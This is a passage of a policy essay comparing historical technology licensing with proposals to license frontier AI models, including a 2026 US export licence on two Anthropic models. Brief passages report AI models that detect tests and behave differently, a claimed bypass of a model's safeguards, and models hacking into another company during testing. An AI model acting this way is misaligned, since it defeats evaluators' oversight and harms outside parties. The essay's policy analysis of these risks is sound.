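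### What people argued at the time

The 1946 consultants explicitly based their argument on concentration of hazard, choke points and verifiability. Other decision makers used fewer criteria. The factors Congress set in 1996 for listing pathogens did not include whether a terrorist could get the same microbe elsewhere. The National Research Council raised that problem in 2004, warning that regulating only American researchers would have little effect because biological tools and information were so widely available.

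A panel on university research produced the clearest list of criteria in 1982, during a dispute over Soviet access to American science. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recommended leaving an area of research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
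- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research stayed unrestricted if it failed even one condition. By 1999 foreign companies sold so many encryption products that commercial cryptography would have failed the last condition. The condition about speed has no counterpart in the table. It makes sense for export controls, which mostly delay a technology's spread, because a two-year lead matters more in a field that changes every year than in one that has barely changed in twenty years.

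Some criteria look decisive only in hindsight. In 1889 Edison and his opponents argued about voltage and insulation. They paid less attention to how electrical fires were local and frequent enough for insurers to learn from, which made the safety code possible. When the government put encryption on the Munitions List in 1954, it had no reason to consider that encryption would one day protect online shoppers. In 1977, when Congress was considering a law on recombinant DNA, the NIH Guidelines looked weak because they bound only scientists with federal funding, but their informality later let the NIH relax them quickly.

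### Events, industries and courts

Recent failures, rather than technical features, explain when governments acted, and each new rule closely fitted the latest failure. Congress regulated transfers of pathogens after a man ordered plague bacteria using a fake letterhead, and regulated possession after the anthrax letters. India's nuclear test led exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

A shocking event is neither necessary nor sufficient for a license. Biologists paused their experiments in 1974 although no accident had occurred, and Feeks's death led New York to cut down wires but not to license the use of electricity. Harris observes that large cyberattacks on Estonia, the Saudi national oil company and the retailer Target did not lead to concerted controls on cyber weapons, perhaps partly because nobody died.

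Companies tend to support rules they already meet and their rivals don't. Edison wanted a voltage limit that his own system satisfied, and Insull wanted commissions that would keep competitors out. Software companies fought the encryption rules, which cost them foreign sales. Harris adds that countries exporting reactors resisted tighter conditions on sales, and that American drug and biotechnology companies opposed on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. No companies lobbied this way over plutonium in 1946, because the government owned all of it.

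American constitutional law protects publishing far more than possession. A court may question a requirement to get a license before posting source code, but the First Amendment gives no right to possess plutonium. Vermeer cites First Amendment cases as one reason the government could no longer enforce its encryption controls. These cases cannot be the whole explanation, because France, which has no First Amendment, decided to lift its stricter controls in 1999, the same year the White House announced the main American relaxation.

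### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Vermeer's 2024 study for RAND, an American research organization, compares four technologies on four traits. A "dual use" technology has both civilian and military uses.

| Technology | Serious risk? | Dual use? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Physical items to control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
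| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only nuclear technology and genetic engineering combine a serious risk with physical assets that a government can control, and Vermeer regards the rules for both as at least partly successful. The internet had controllable cables and computers but posed no obvious danger at the start, so the American government left it mostly to private bodies. Encryption posed a serious risk but had no such physical assets, and the controls on it failed. This pattern fits the nine criteria fairly well, but the four traits leave out foreign availability and the value of wide use. Without those two, it is hard to explain why the government dropped its encryption controls in 2000 and not in 1980.

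The entry listing genetic engineering as not dual-use is doubtful. According to a footnote, the entry describes policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, and Vermeer treats biological weapons separately because an international norm forbids them. But people at Asilomar knew about the military use. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes David Baltimore's opening remarks, in which he called the technique "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then ruled the subject out of discussion. A working group had just asked for a treaty banning genetically altered microbes for any military purpose.

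Baltimore apparently learned only after the conference, from an American arms control official, that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered new weapons. This casts doubt on the explanation that the organizers left weapons out because a treaty dealt with them. At the final session, Baltimore instead attributed the omission to disagreement among participants over whether a ban would violate the right of free inquiry.

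The Soviet government had no doubt that the new biotechnology had military uses. The National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes how the government set up a large program based on it at about the time that President Nixon ended the American weapons program in 1969. According to Cobb, FERMENT, the Soviet project that used recombinant DNA, began before Asilomar.

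A treaty against using a technology as a weapon is evidence that someone could use it that way, so the entry should be "Yes." That makes all four technologies dual-use, so the trait no longer distinguishes between them. The correction also limits what we can learn from Asilomar. Vermeer suggests that the rules for genetic engineering might suit forms of AI that are easy to obtain but dangerous. Those rules worked well against accidents by scientists who wanted to be careful, but did nothing to stop the Soviet program.

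### A simple decision rule

The criteria often conflict, so a regulator needs some way of weighing them. One rule is to require a license if

p × H × e > B × d + C.

On the left, p is the yearly probability of the harm without a license, H is the size of the harm, and e is the share of it a license would avert. On the right, B is the yearly benefit of open use, d is the share of that benefit a license would destroy, and C is the yearly cost of running the system.

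Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a technology has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. At the roughly $13 million that the US Department of Transportation has used as the value of preventing one death, that is equivalent to about 38,000 deaths. A license would avert 60 percent of the harm. Open use is worth $20 billion a year, the license would destroy a tenth of that, and running it would cost $0.5 billion. Then

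harm averted = 0.01 × $500 billion × 0.6 = $3 billion a year,

cost = $20 billion × 0.1 + $0.5 billion = $2.5 billion a year,

and the license is worthwhile. Now suppose that foreign companies sell a good substitute, so the license averts only 20 percent of the harm. The benefit falls to $1 billion and the license is no longer worthwhile, although the technology is exactly as dangerous as before. With these numbers, e has to be above 0.5 to justify the license.

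A license can pass this test without being the best choice. A general license might avert only 40 percent of the harm but destroy just 2 percent of the benefit and cost $0.1 billion to run. Averting that harm would be worth $2 billion a year and the total cost would be $0.5 billion, so the net benefit would be $1.5 billion, three times that of the specific license. The regulator should compare every available instrument, including liability, and choose the one with the largest net benefit.

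Most of the nine criteria affect one of these terms. The worst harm is H, the value of wide use is B, and choke points, verifiability and foreign availability determine e. Governments relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA because evidence about K-12 lowered p, and those on cryptography because foreign products lowered e while online commerce raised B. Licenses for pathogens can be worthwhile even with a fairly low e, because H is enormous and few people lose anything. A license can also do harm, as export-grade encryption did, and that harm belongs on the right-hand side with the other losses.

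### Where the rule fails

Nobody could have given a value for p for recombinant DNA in 1974. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, whom Fredrickson quotes, recalled that the benefits and hazards were hidden in "concentric circles of ignorance" that scientists could not penetrate without doing the experiments. In the example, the specific license is worthwhile if p is above about 0.83 percent. But if reasonable estimates of p run from 0.1 to 5 percent, the harm averted could range from $0.3 billion to $15 billion a year, and the regulator can't use the rule to decide without evidence of whether p is above or below 0.83 percent.

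When the imagined harm H is very large, such as the end of civilization, almost any probability above zero seems to justify a license. Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case had this flaw. The remedy is to estimate e as carefully as H.

Irreversible harm is harder to handle, because the rule treats each year separately. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a company that learns about a technology in two ways, by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up may make a dangerous technology permanent, and waiting delays the gains.

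Which kind of learning is available can reverse the decision. Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it yields $20 billion a year until a date ten years away. Otherwise it yields nothing and does $1,000 billion of permanent damage once released. Releasing it now has an expected value of

0.9 × $200 billion − 0.1 × $1,000 billion = $80 billion.

Releasing the technology now looks like a good bet, but waiting is better if a year of study would show whether it is safe. The company could then release it only if it is safe, with nine years of benefits remaining. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × $180 billion = $162 billion, about twice the value of releasing now. If the danger can be discovered only through use, a year's delay lowers the value of release from $80 billion to $62 billion.

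It is often best to learn from small-scale use. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who does not know how a developer learns and wants the best worst-case result. It proves that a fixed tax on risky research, combined with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation, can achieve this. The limit caps the damage. The tax hardly distorts the developer's own decision to stop, so when the evidence is bad enough for the developer to give up, the regulator would want it to stop too. The NIH's ten-liter limit on some bacterial cultures worked a little like this hard limit, though nobody derived it from a model.

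### The limits of five famous cases

Five cases are too few to test nine criteria. Imagine that each criterion were a coin toss, giving a random yes or no for each technology. Any one of them would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching the pattern of licensed and unlicensed cases exactly. With nine such criteria, the chance that at least one would match is

1 − (31/32)⁹ ≈ 25 percent.

A perfect match in a table this small is weak evidence that a criterion decided the cases, and a match is even easier to find if criteria can be combined. There are still good reasons, apart from the table, to expect great harm to lead to licensing.

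The pattern also depends on what counts as a license and when the cases are classified. In 1990 the United States was licensing encryption exports, so a table made that year would have listed cryptography among the licensed technologies. The cases are mostly American, and they influenced each other. Nobody can observe what would have happened if plutonium had been sold freely.

The selection is further biased because people remember dramatic cases such as Hiroshima and Asilomar and forget the many technologies that officials licensed or ignored without incident. Driving is an ordinary case that breaks the pattern. One driver can do little harm compared with a nuclear weapon, and most adults want to drive, so by the two criteria that best separate the five cases, driving would not need a license. Yet nearly every country requires a specific license. The decision rule fits this case better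 than the table does, because road deaths are common, a test screens out some people who cannot drive safely, and the license is a small burden on each driver.

People can also choose a precedent to get the answer they want about AI. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, observes that the case for export controls on open models depends on whether they resemble nuclear weapons or public-key cryptography. Klyman and Piliero mention Cambridge researchers who collected 55 analogies for AI, from which one could choose almost 3.5 million different sets of five. Vermeer chose his four precedents partly because influential people had already proposed them as models. This is a sensible way to test popular arguments, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of technologies.

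### Three analogies for AI

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are right that both may be able to cause a catastrophe and that both depend on scarce physical inputs. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialized chips, and according to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of this computing power. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which rejects the comparison, concedes that the supply chain is narrow. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

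The article objects that computing power is a weaker choke point than plutonium. Smugglers have taken advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need. It also argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI, like that of electricity, rises gradually with performance, so a country denied the best chips can still get much of the benefit from slightly worse ones.

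Model weights also differ from plutonium because a developer can copy them at almost no cost. A country that gives away a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less, and the recipient cannot duplicate it. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for thinking about how people make advanced models than about what happens once others have the weights.

Electricity is the natural comparison for people who see AI as a general-purpose technology. Banks, hospitals and factories all use both, and one license could hardly cover so many uses. AI Frontiers proposes that existing institutions set standards for AI in each field, much as insurers and cities did for wiring. This approach depends on accidents being small, frequent and informative. Many AI errors probably are, such as a wrong answer to a customer's question.

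The comparison is weaker for harms that spread. A badly wired house endangers its neighbors, but a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy, and a criminal can use the model against strangers in another country. Electricity also spread slowly enough for insurers to spend decades studying fires, whereas Klyman and Piliero report that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within months.

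Genetic engineering is an attractive model because scientists noticed the possible danger early, accepted limits and relaxed them as they learned more. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) judges that the fears expressed at Asilomar were greatly overstated, and notes that the NIH tightened some rules while it loosened others. In AI, as in biology, many of the warnings have come from researchers themselves, and private developers have looked to national and international bodies for guidance.

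The biologists of 1974 were a small community that agreed on what worried them, and most needed federal grants. Vermeer notes that AI researchers had no such agreement when an open letter called for a pause in 2023, and that many of its signatories ignored it. AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so a government cannot control them by withholding grants. People who cite Asilomar also know that the experiments turned out to be mostly safe, which nobody knew in 1974. Asilomar supports strict rules that officials can relax as evidence comes in, but it doesn't show whether the danger from AI will also turn out to be small.

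## Closed frontier AI models

The United States first required a license for specific AI models on June 12, 2026, and withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic offers to customers as a service. No federal law provides for licensing AI models as such, so the government used its power to control exports.

The criteria from the historical cases partly support licensing the few companies that build closed frontier models. They offer little support for what officials did in June 2026, which was to require permission for particular models without explaining how a model could qualify.

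### From Mythos Preview to a voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, so that they could repair their systems first. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the danger, and that Anthropic had given access to another 150 organizations by June 2. In effect Anthropic was issuing its own specific licenses, with no basis in law.

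Officials wanted to see such models early. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that some favored giving the government first access but no power to block a release. President Trump called off signing one order on May 21 because he feared it would make American companies lose their lead over China. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version he signed on June 2 gave the government 30 days to review a model instead of 90.

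The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the director of the NSA to decide which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," and may work with officials to choose those partners. The review therefore comes before the first outside customers get the model, possibly long before the public does. Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

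Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but warned that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

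### Eighteen days under license

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse for hacking, some of which Mythos 5 lacks. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to fewer customers.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere (quoted in News Times, 2026). This was a specific license, and the requirement applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced that it could comply only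 by disabling both models for every customer, so Americans temporarily lost access as well.

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, but an administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that the reasons included another company's claim to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards and Anthropic's refusal to pause the release when asked. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

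The last reason is the most persuasive, because even a short delay can help if people use it to repair their systems. But the shutdown also took the models away from people who were using them for defense. Similarly, when New York turned off its arc lights in 1889, it removed a danger but left the streets dark.

Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other companies' public models could already do the same things. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what other available tools already pose. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the government published no evidence against it. The company also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

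Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had given the government its case by describing its own product as a weapon.

The legal basis was untested. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on an existing export regulation. A letter to him from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) called the action a significant new use of export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that agencies had not reviewed the decision jointly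 and did not have to. The second claim is open to argument, because the section of the act that Lutnick cited covers technologies identified through an interagency process, which must consider foreign development of the technology and the effect of controls on American research. The regulation he cited may not require such a process.

On June 26 Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 without a license. He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work on protocols and standards, but did not explain what these were, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he ended the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

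Meanwhile the government restricted a second company's models without sending a letter. OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI had praised the executive order, so the restriction on its models is some evidence that officials were worried about security and not merely punishing Anthropic.

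Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, had argued that the order would create compulsory licensing in practice. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed," including the administration. The events of June support him. Learner drivers can read the rules of the road before their test, but Anthropic learned of the requirement three days after releasing Fable 5, and OpenAI had no published standard to meet.

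### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline in early August and declined to publish it. An official told Axios that the government does not need to broadcast something just because it is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

People who attended the briefings described the framework to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly, and it exempts open models. During the 30-day review, which would involve officials from several agencies, the government would keep the model in a secure environment and log everyone who used it. Axios reported in September that companies invited to an early-August meeting could not photograph or scan the document, and that the final version had no process for publicly reporting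 incidents that occur before a model's release.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass or to hide what it can do. That does not justify hiding the rules about who must take the test, how long it lasts and what happens afterwards. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the big companies have read the rules. Smaller companies may not volunteer for a review they know little about, according to Semafor.

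The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in public (Nolan, 2026).

It is hard to judge how voluntary the framework is. A developer can legally refuse a review, but every developer has seen the government shut off a rival's best model within a week of its release, which is a strong reason to cooperate. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

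### Laws that require notice but no license

Several governments already regulate frontier models by statute without making developers wait for permission. They decide which models to cover mainly by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (essentially the model's weights) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

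| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
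| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations, with a similar revenue test | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |

The EU law comes closest to licensing. A company may release a model without approval, but the Commission can later require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. The state laws rely more on publicity and reporting. They may not last, since a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

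A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. The rule would have applied the same published test to every developer, unlike the letter of June 2026, which named two products of one company.

Britain has no frontier AI law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, depends on developers' cooperation, so it has no guaranteed access to a model before release, and nobody has to act if its assessment differs from the company's. The gaps include having no power to restrict or halt a model's use, no mandatory incident reports, and no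 controls on how companies use models internally before release.

The committee wants evidence of safety before release, though it does not list the absence of a license as a gap in itself. Requiring that evidence would amount to a license if an official could stop a release by rejecting it. The committee also recognizes that most of the companies building advanced models are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. In practice, Britain could stop a foreign company from serving British customers but not from building the model.

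In October the British government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies, test their models and punish those that refused. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that regulation already delays access to the best models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law to cause its delays, so the figures are weak evidence of how much licensing would delay releases.

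### Proposals for licensing developers

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and revoke the license if a company broke safety standards. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest early case for regulating frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They argued that these models differ from ordinary products because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the abilities spread quickly to others. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards. Their stronger option for enforcement was licensing, and they considered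 requiring a license to deploy a model and perhaps also to train one. They acknowledged that licensing might protect established companies from competition.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied to such proposals in a June 2023 essay arguing that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. The cost of training a model of any given ability falls quickly, so a regulator would have to watch more and more people to control that ability. They also thought licensing would leave society dependent on a few companies, so a single flaw could affect thousands of products at once. They preferred to strengthen society's defenses, for example by finding and fixing software flaws.

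Their first argument is strong against a license meant to control an ability forever, but weaker against one that covers only the frontier, where training remains expensive, and aims to give defenders a few months' head start. That head start may be short, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and by late June OpenAI had a model that officials also wanted to restrict. Their second argument applies to any license that is expensive to get, because fewer companies would survive under it.

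In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. A law might apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Regulators would examine how the company protects its weights, tests its systems and uses them internally. Banking law works similarly, because a bank's safety depends on how managers run the whole business as well as on each loan.

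Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for licensing companies. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents of its own, according to Fortune (2026). The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a license to release a model would not have prevented it, but a company license could have required OpenAI to contain its models during testing. A spending threshold would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, so the law would still need some test of what models can do.

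In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international version, writing that the world would probably need something like the IAEA to inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and limit their use. An AI agency could count chips and visit data centers, but the IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material would not reveal stolen model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Governments took 24 years to get from the first plan for nuclear control to a working treaty, and the IAEA still could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The British committee is nonetheless collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention that the UK could promote in 2027.

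### Few developers, many users

Three companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, commented on the draft American framework, and the Commerce Department also has agreements to test models from Microsoft and xAI. A regulator could study each licensed company closely even if there were twenty, far fewer than the 230 organizations that the Select Agent Program supervises.

The number of users weighs against licensing each one. Anthropic described its suspended service as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. On the criterion of ordinary use, closed models resemble electricity and encryption far more than plutonium, and requiring every user to have a license would be absurd.

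A model's hacking ability complicates the comparison because some of its benefits reach people who never use the model. If a browser company uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw, everyone who uses the browser is safer, much as patients benefit from a vaccine without handling the microbe. A limited release therefore gives the public some of the protection, but it does little for a hospital or town council that runs its own old software, which nobody else will repair.

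When only a few companies hold licenses, officials can also gain too much power over each one. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for later administrations, and it prefers voluntary testing. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this fear reasonable, even if officials had sincere worries about Fable 5. But a company can refuse voluntary testing when it matters most. Published standards and a right to appeal in court would reduce the risk of political abuse while leaving officials able to act.

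### Data centers as a choke point

Training a frontier model takes far more equipment than a company can easily hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice achieves perhaps 40 percent of that during training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations therefore takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 30,000 chips running for three months. They would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Newer chips need less time and power, but developers have used the improvement mainly to train larger models.

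A government can find a data center of this size and require its owner to report large customers. It would have more trouble telling what the chips are doing, because a data center that trains a model looks much like one that runs a trained model for customers. To check, the government would need to see the company's records or monitor the chips themselves. Data centers are therefore a better choke point than any that existed for encryption, though not as good as nuclear reprocessing plants, which have few other uses.

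The choke point also applies only to training. Someone who steals the weights of a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. A license for closed models would therefore have to cover the security of the weights, because a single theft could defeat it.

### A service that the developer can switch off

Anthropic disabled both models within hours of receiving the letter. Nobody could have withdrawn a released pathogen or a published cipher this way. If a danger emerges after release, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards, suspend some customers or withdraw the model, so officials have less need to resolve every doubt beforehand.

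A recall cannot undo everything. A criminal who has used the model to steal from a bank keeps the money, and one who has used it to find an unknown software flaw can still exploit that flaw. A model may also do harm inside the company before its release. As more hospitals, banks and governments depend on these services, withdrawing one will become more expensive, which is the entrenchment that Collingridge described. The June shutdown affected Fable 5 only three days after its release, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Shutting down a service that businesses had relied on for two years would do much more damage.

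### Disputed tests of danger

Licensing officials need a way to tell which applicants to reject. Nuclear regulators can weigh plutonium, so a licensee with 5 kilograms cannot plausibly claim to have 1 kilogram. Nobody has a comparable unit for hacking ability. In June, for example, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a reported weakness in a model mattered.

Independent evidence was also mixed. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed public information about Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. A regulator could cite the jump to refuse a license or the uncertainty to grant one.

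Tests are also better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Getting a model to do something harmful proves that it can, but if testers fail, another team with more time may succeed, and some models can detect a test and behave differently during it. An official who required proof of safety would therefore never approve anything, while one who rejected only models proven dangerous might approve a model that the testers had not understood.

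The NSA's classified benchmark at least measures the danger directly, but the executive order limits it to hacking. A model with only modest hacking ability could still give dangerous help to someone making a biological weapon.

### Thresholds that age

The number of operations used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's danger, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ after 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would by then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

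A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips become cheaper, more companies will use more than 10²⁵ operations to train models that are well behind the frontier. Key-length limits on encryption became outdated in a similar way. The EU can revise its threshold without a new law, and a developer whose model exceeds it may argue that the model does not pose the presumed risks.

The count of training operations also misses some sources of ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 from a base model that took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. In January 2025, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several tests. Reasoning models also improve when they use more computing on each answer, which the count leaves out. The count is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine, but not which to forbid.

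### Free speech and the need for a statute

A court might treat a license requirement for releasing a model as a prior restraint on speech, like the rules on encryption code that Daniel Bernstein challenged. The comparison is weaker for a closed model, because Bernstein wanted to publish his code for others to read, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells a service. Developers can answer that a chatbot produces language and that customers have a right to receive it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Higher courts have not settled the question.

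If the output does count as speech, the Supreme Court's 1965 decision on film licensing, *Freedman v. Maryland*, indicates what a lawful system would need. The Court required the censor to decide within a short fixed time, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that it was not protected speech. The letter of June 12 had none of these safeguards. It applied "until further notice" and gave no reasons, and the 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary rules on challenging agencies in court. The appeals court in Bernstein's case objected to similar defects in the encryption rules.

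The executive branch probably cannot require licenses for the leading AI models on its own. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system created without a statute. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and licensing these models would surely qualify. Export law gives the president some authority, but it concerns foreigners' access and is poorly suited to a danger that American users could also cause.

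### A license for the company

The criteria support licensing the developers of closed frontier models and exempting their users, just as the rules for smoke detectors require a license of the maker but not the owner. Congress could require a specific license for any company that spends more than about $1 billion a year developing AI, and use a capability test to cover smaller companies whose models are just as dangerous. License holders would have to protect their weights from theft, contain models during testing, report serious incidents and give government testers access. These requirements address dangers that switching off the service cannot fix, and security rules raise fewer free-speech objections than rules about what a company may release.

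Liability is unlikely to be enough on its own. Shavell considers both a company's assets and the chance of a successful suit against it. Investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so it could pay for many accidents that would bankrupt an ordinary company. But if an outsider used its model for an attack, a suit would be unlikely to succeed, because the victims might never trace the attack to the model or persuade a court to hold its developer liable.

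The company could then release each new model under a general license. It would notify the agency about 30 days before release and share its test results, and could proceed unless the agency objected in time. To suspend a model before or after release, the agency would have to give written reasons and defend them promptly in court. This is close to the statutory power Anthropic asked for.

Requiring approval for every model would be harder to justify, mainly because of delay. Suppose that frontier models are worth $200 billion a year to their users, growing by $100 billion a year. If approval makes every release a month late, users are always a month behind, which costs them about $8.3 billion a year ($100 billion / 12). If a catastrophe would do $1,000 billion of harm and the review would avert 30 percent of the risk, approval is worthwhile only if the yearly probability of a catastrophe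 is above a threshold of 2.8 percent. If officials worked alongside the company's own testers and added only a week, that threshold would fall to about 0.6 percent. These numbers are invented, but informed people's estimates of the real probability differ by far more than the two thresholds do.

The conclusion could change if better tests reliably showed that a model would help an amateur start an epidemic. Requiring a license for that specific model would then be as reasonable as requiring one for the pathogen. The case for any license could be weaker if a developer abroad published an equally capable model a few months later, because American rules would then delay access only briefly.

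## Open-weight general-purpose AI models

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can turn a software flaw into a working attack with little human help. Anyone can now download the weights, and the release can't be undone. The same month, the White House finished its framework for reviewing new AI models, which reportedly exempts open-weight models.

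The exemption seems backward, because publishing weights is the only kind of release a developer cannot reverse. But an American license would prevent little harm now, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and only a few months behind the best closed ones. A license would be warranted for an American model far ahead of every other open-weight model, or for a model that could help an amateur start an epidemic.

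### What a developer gives up

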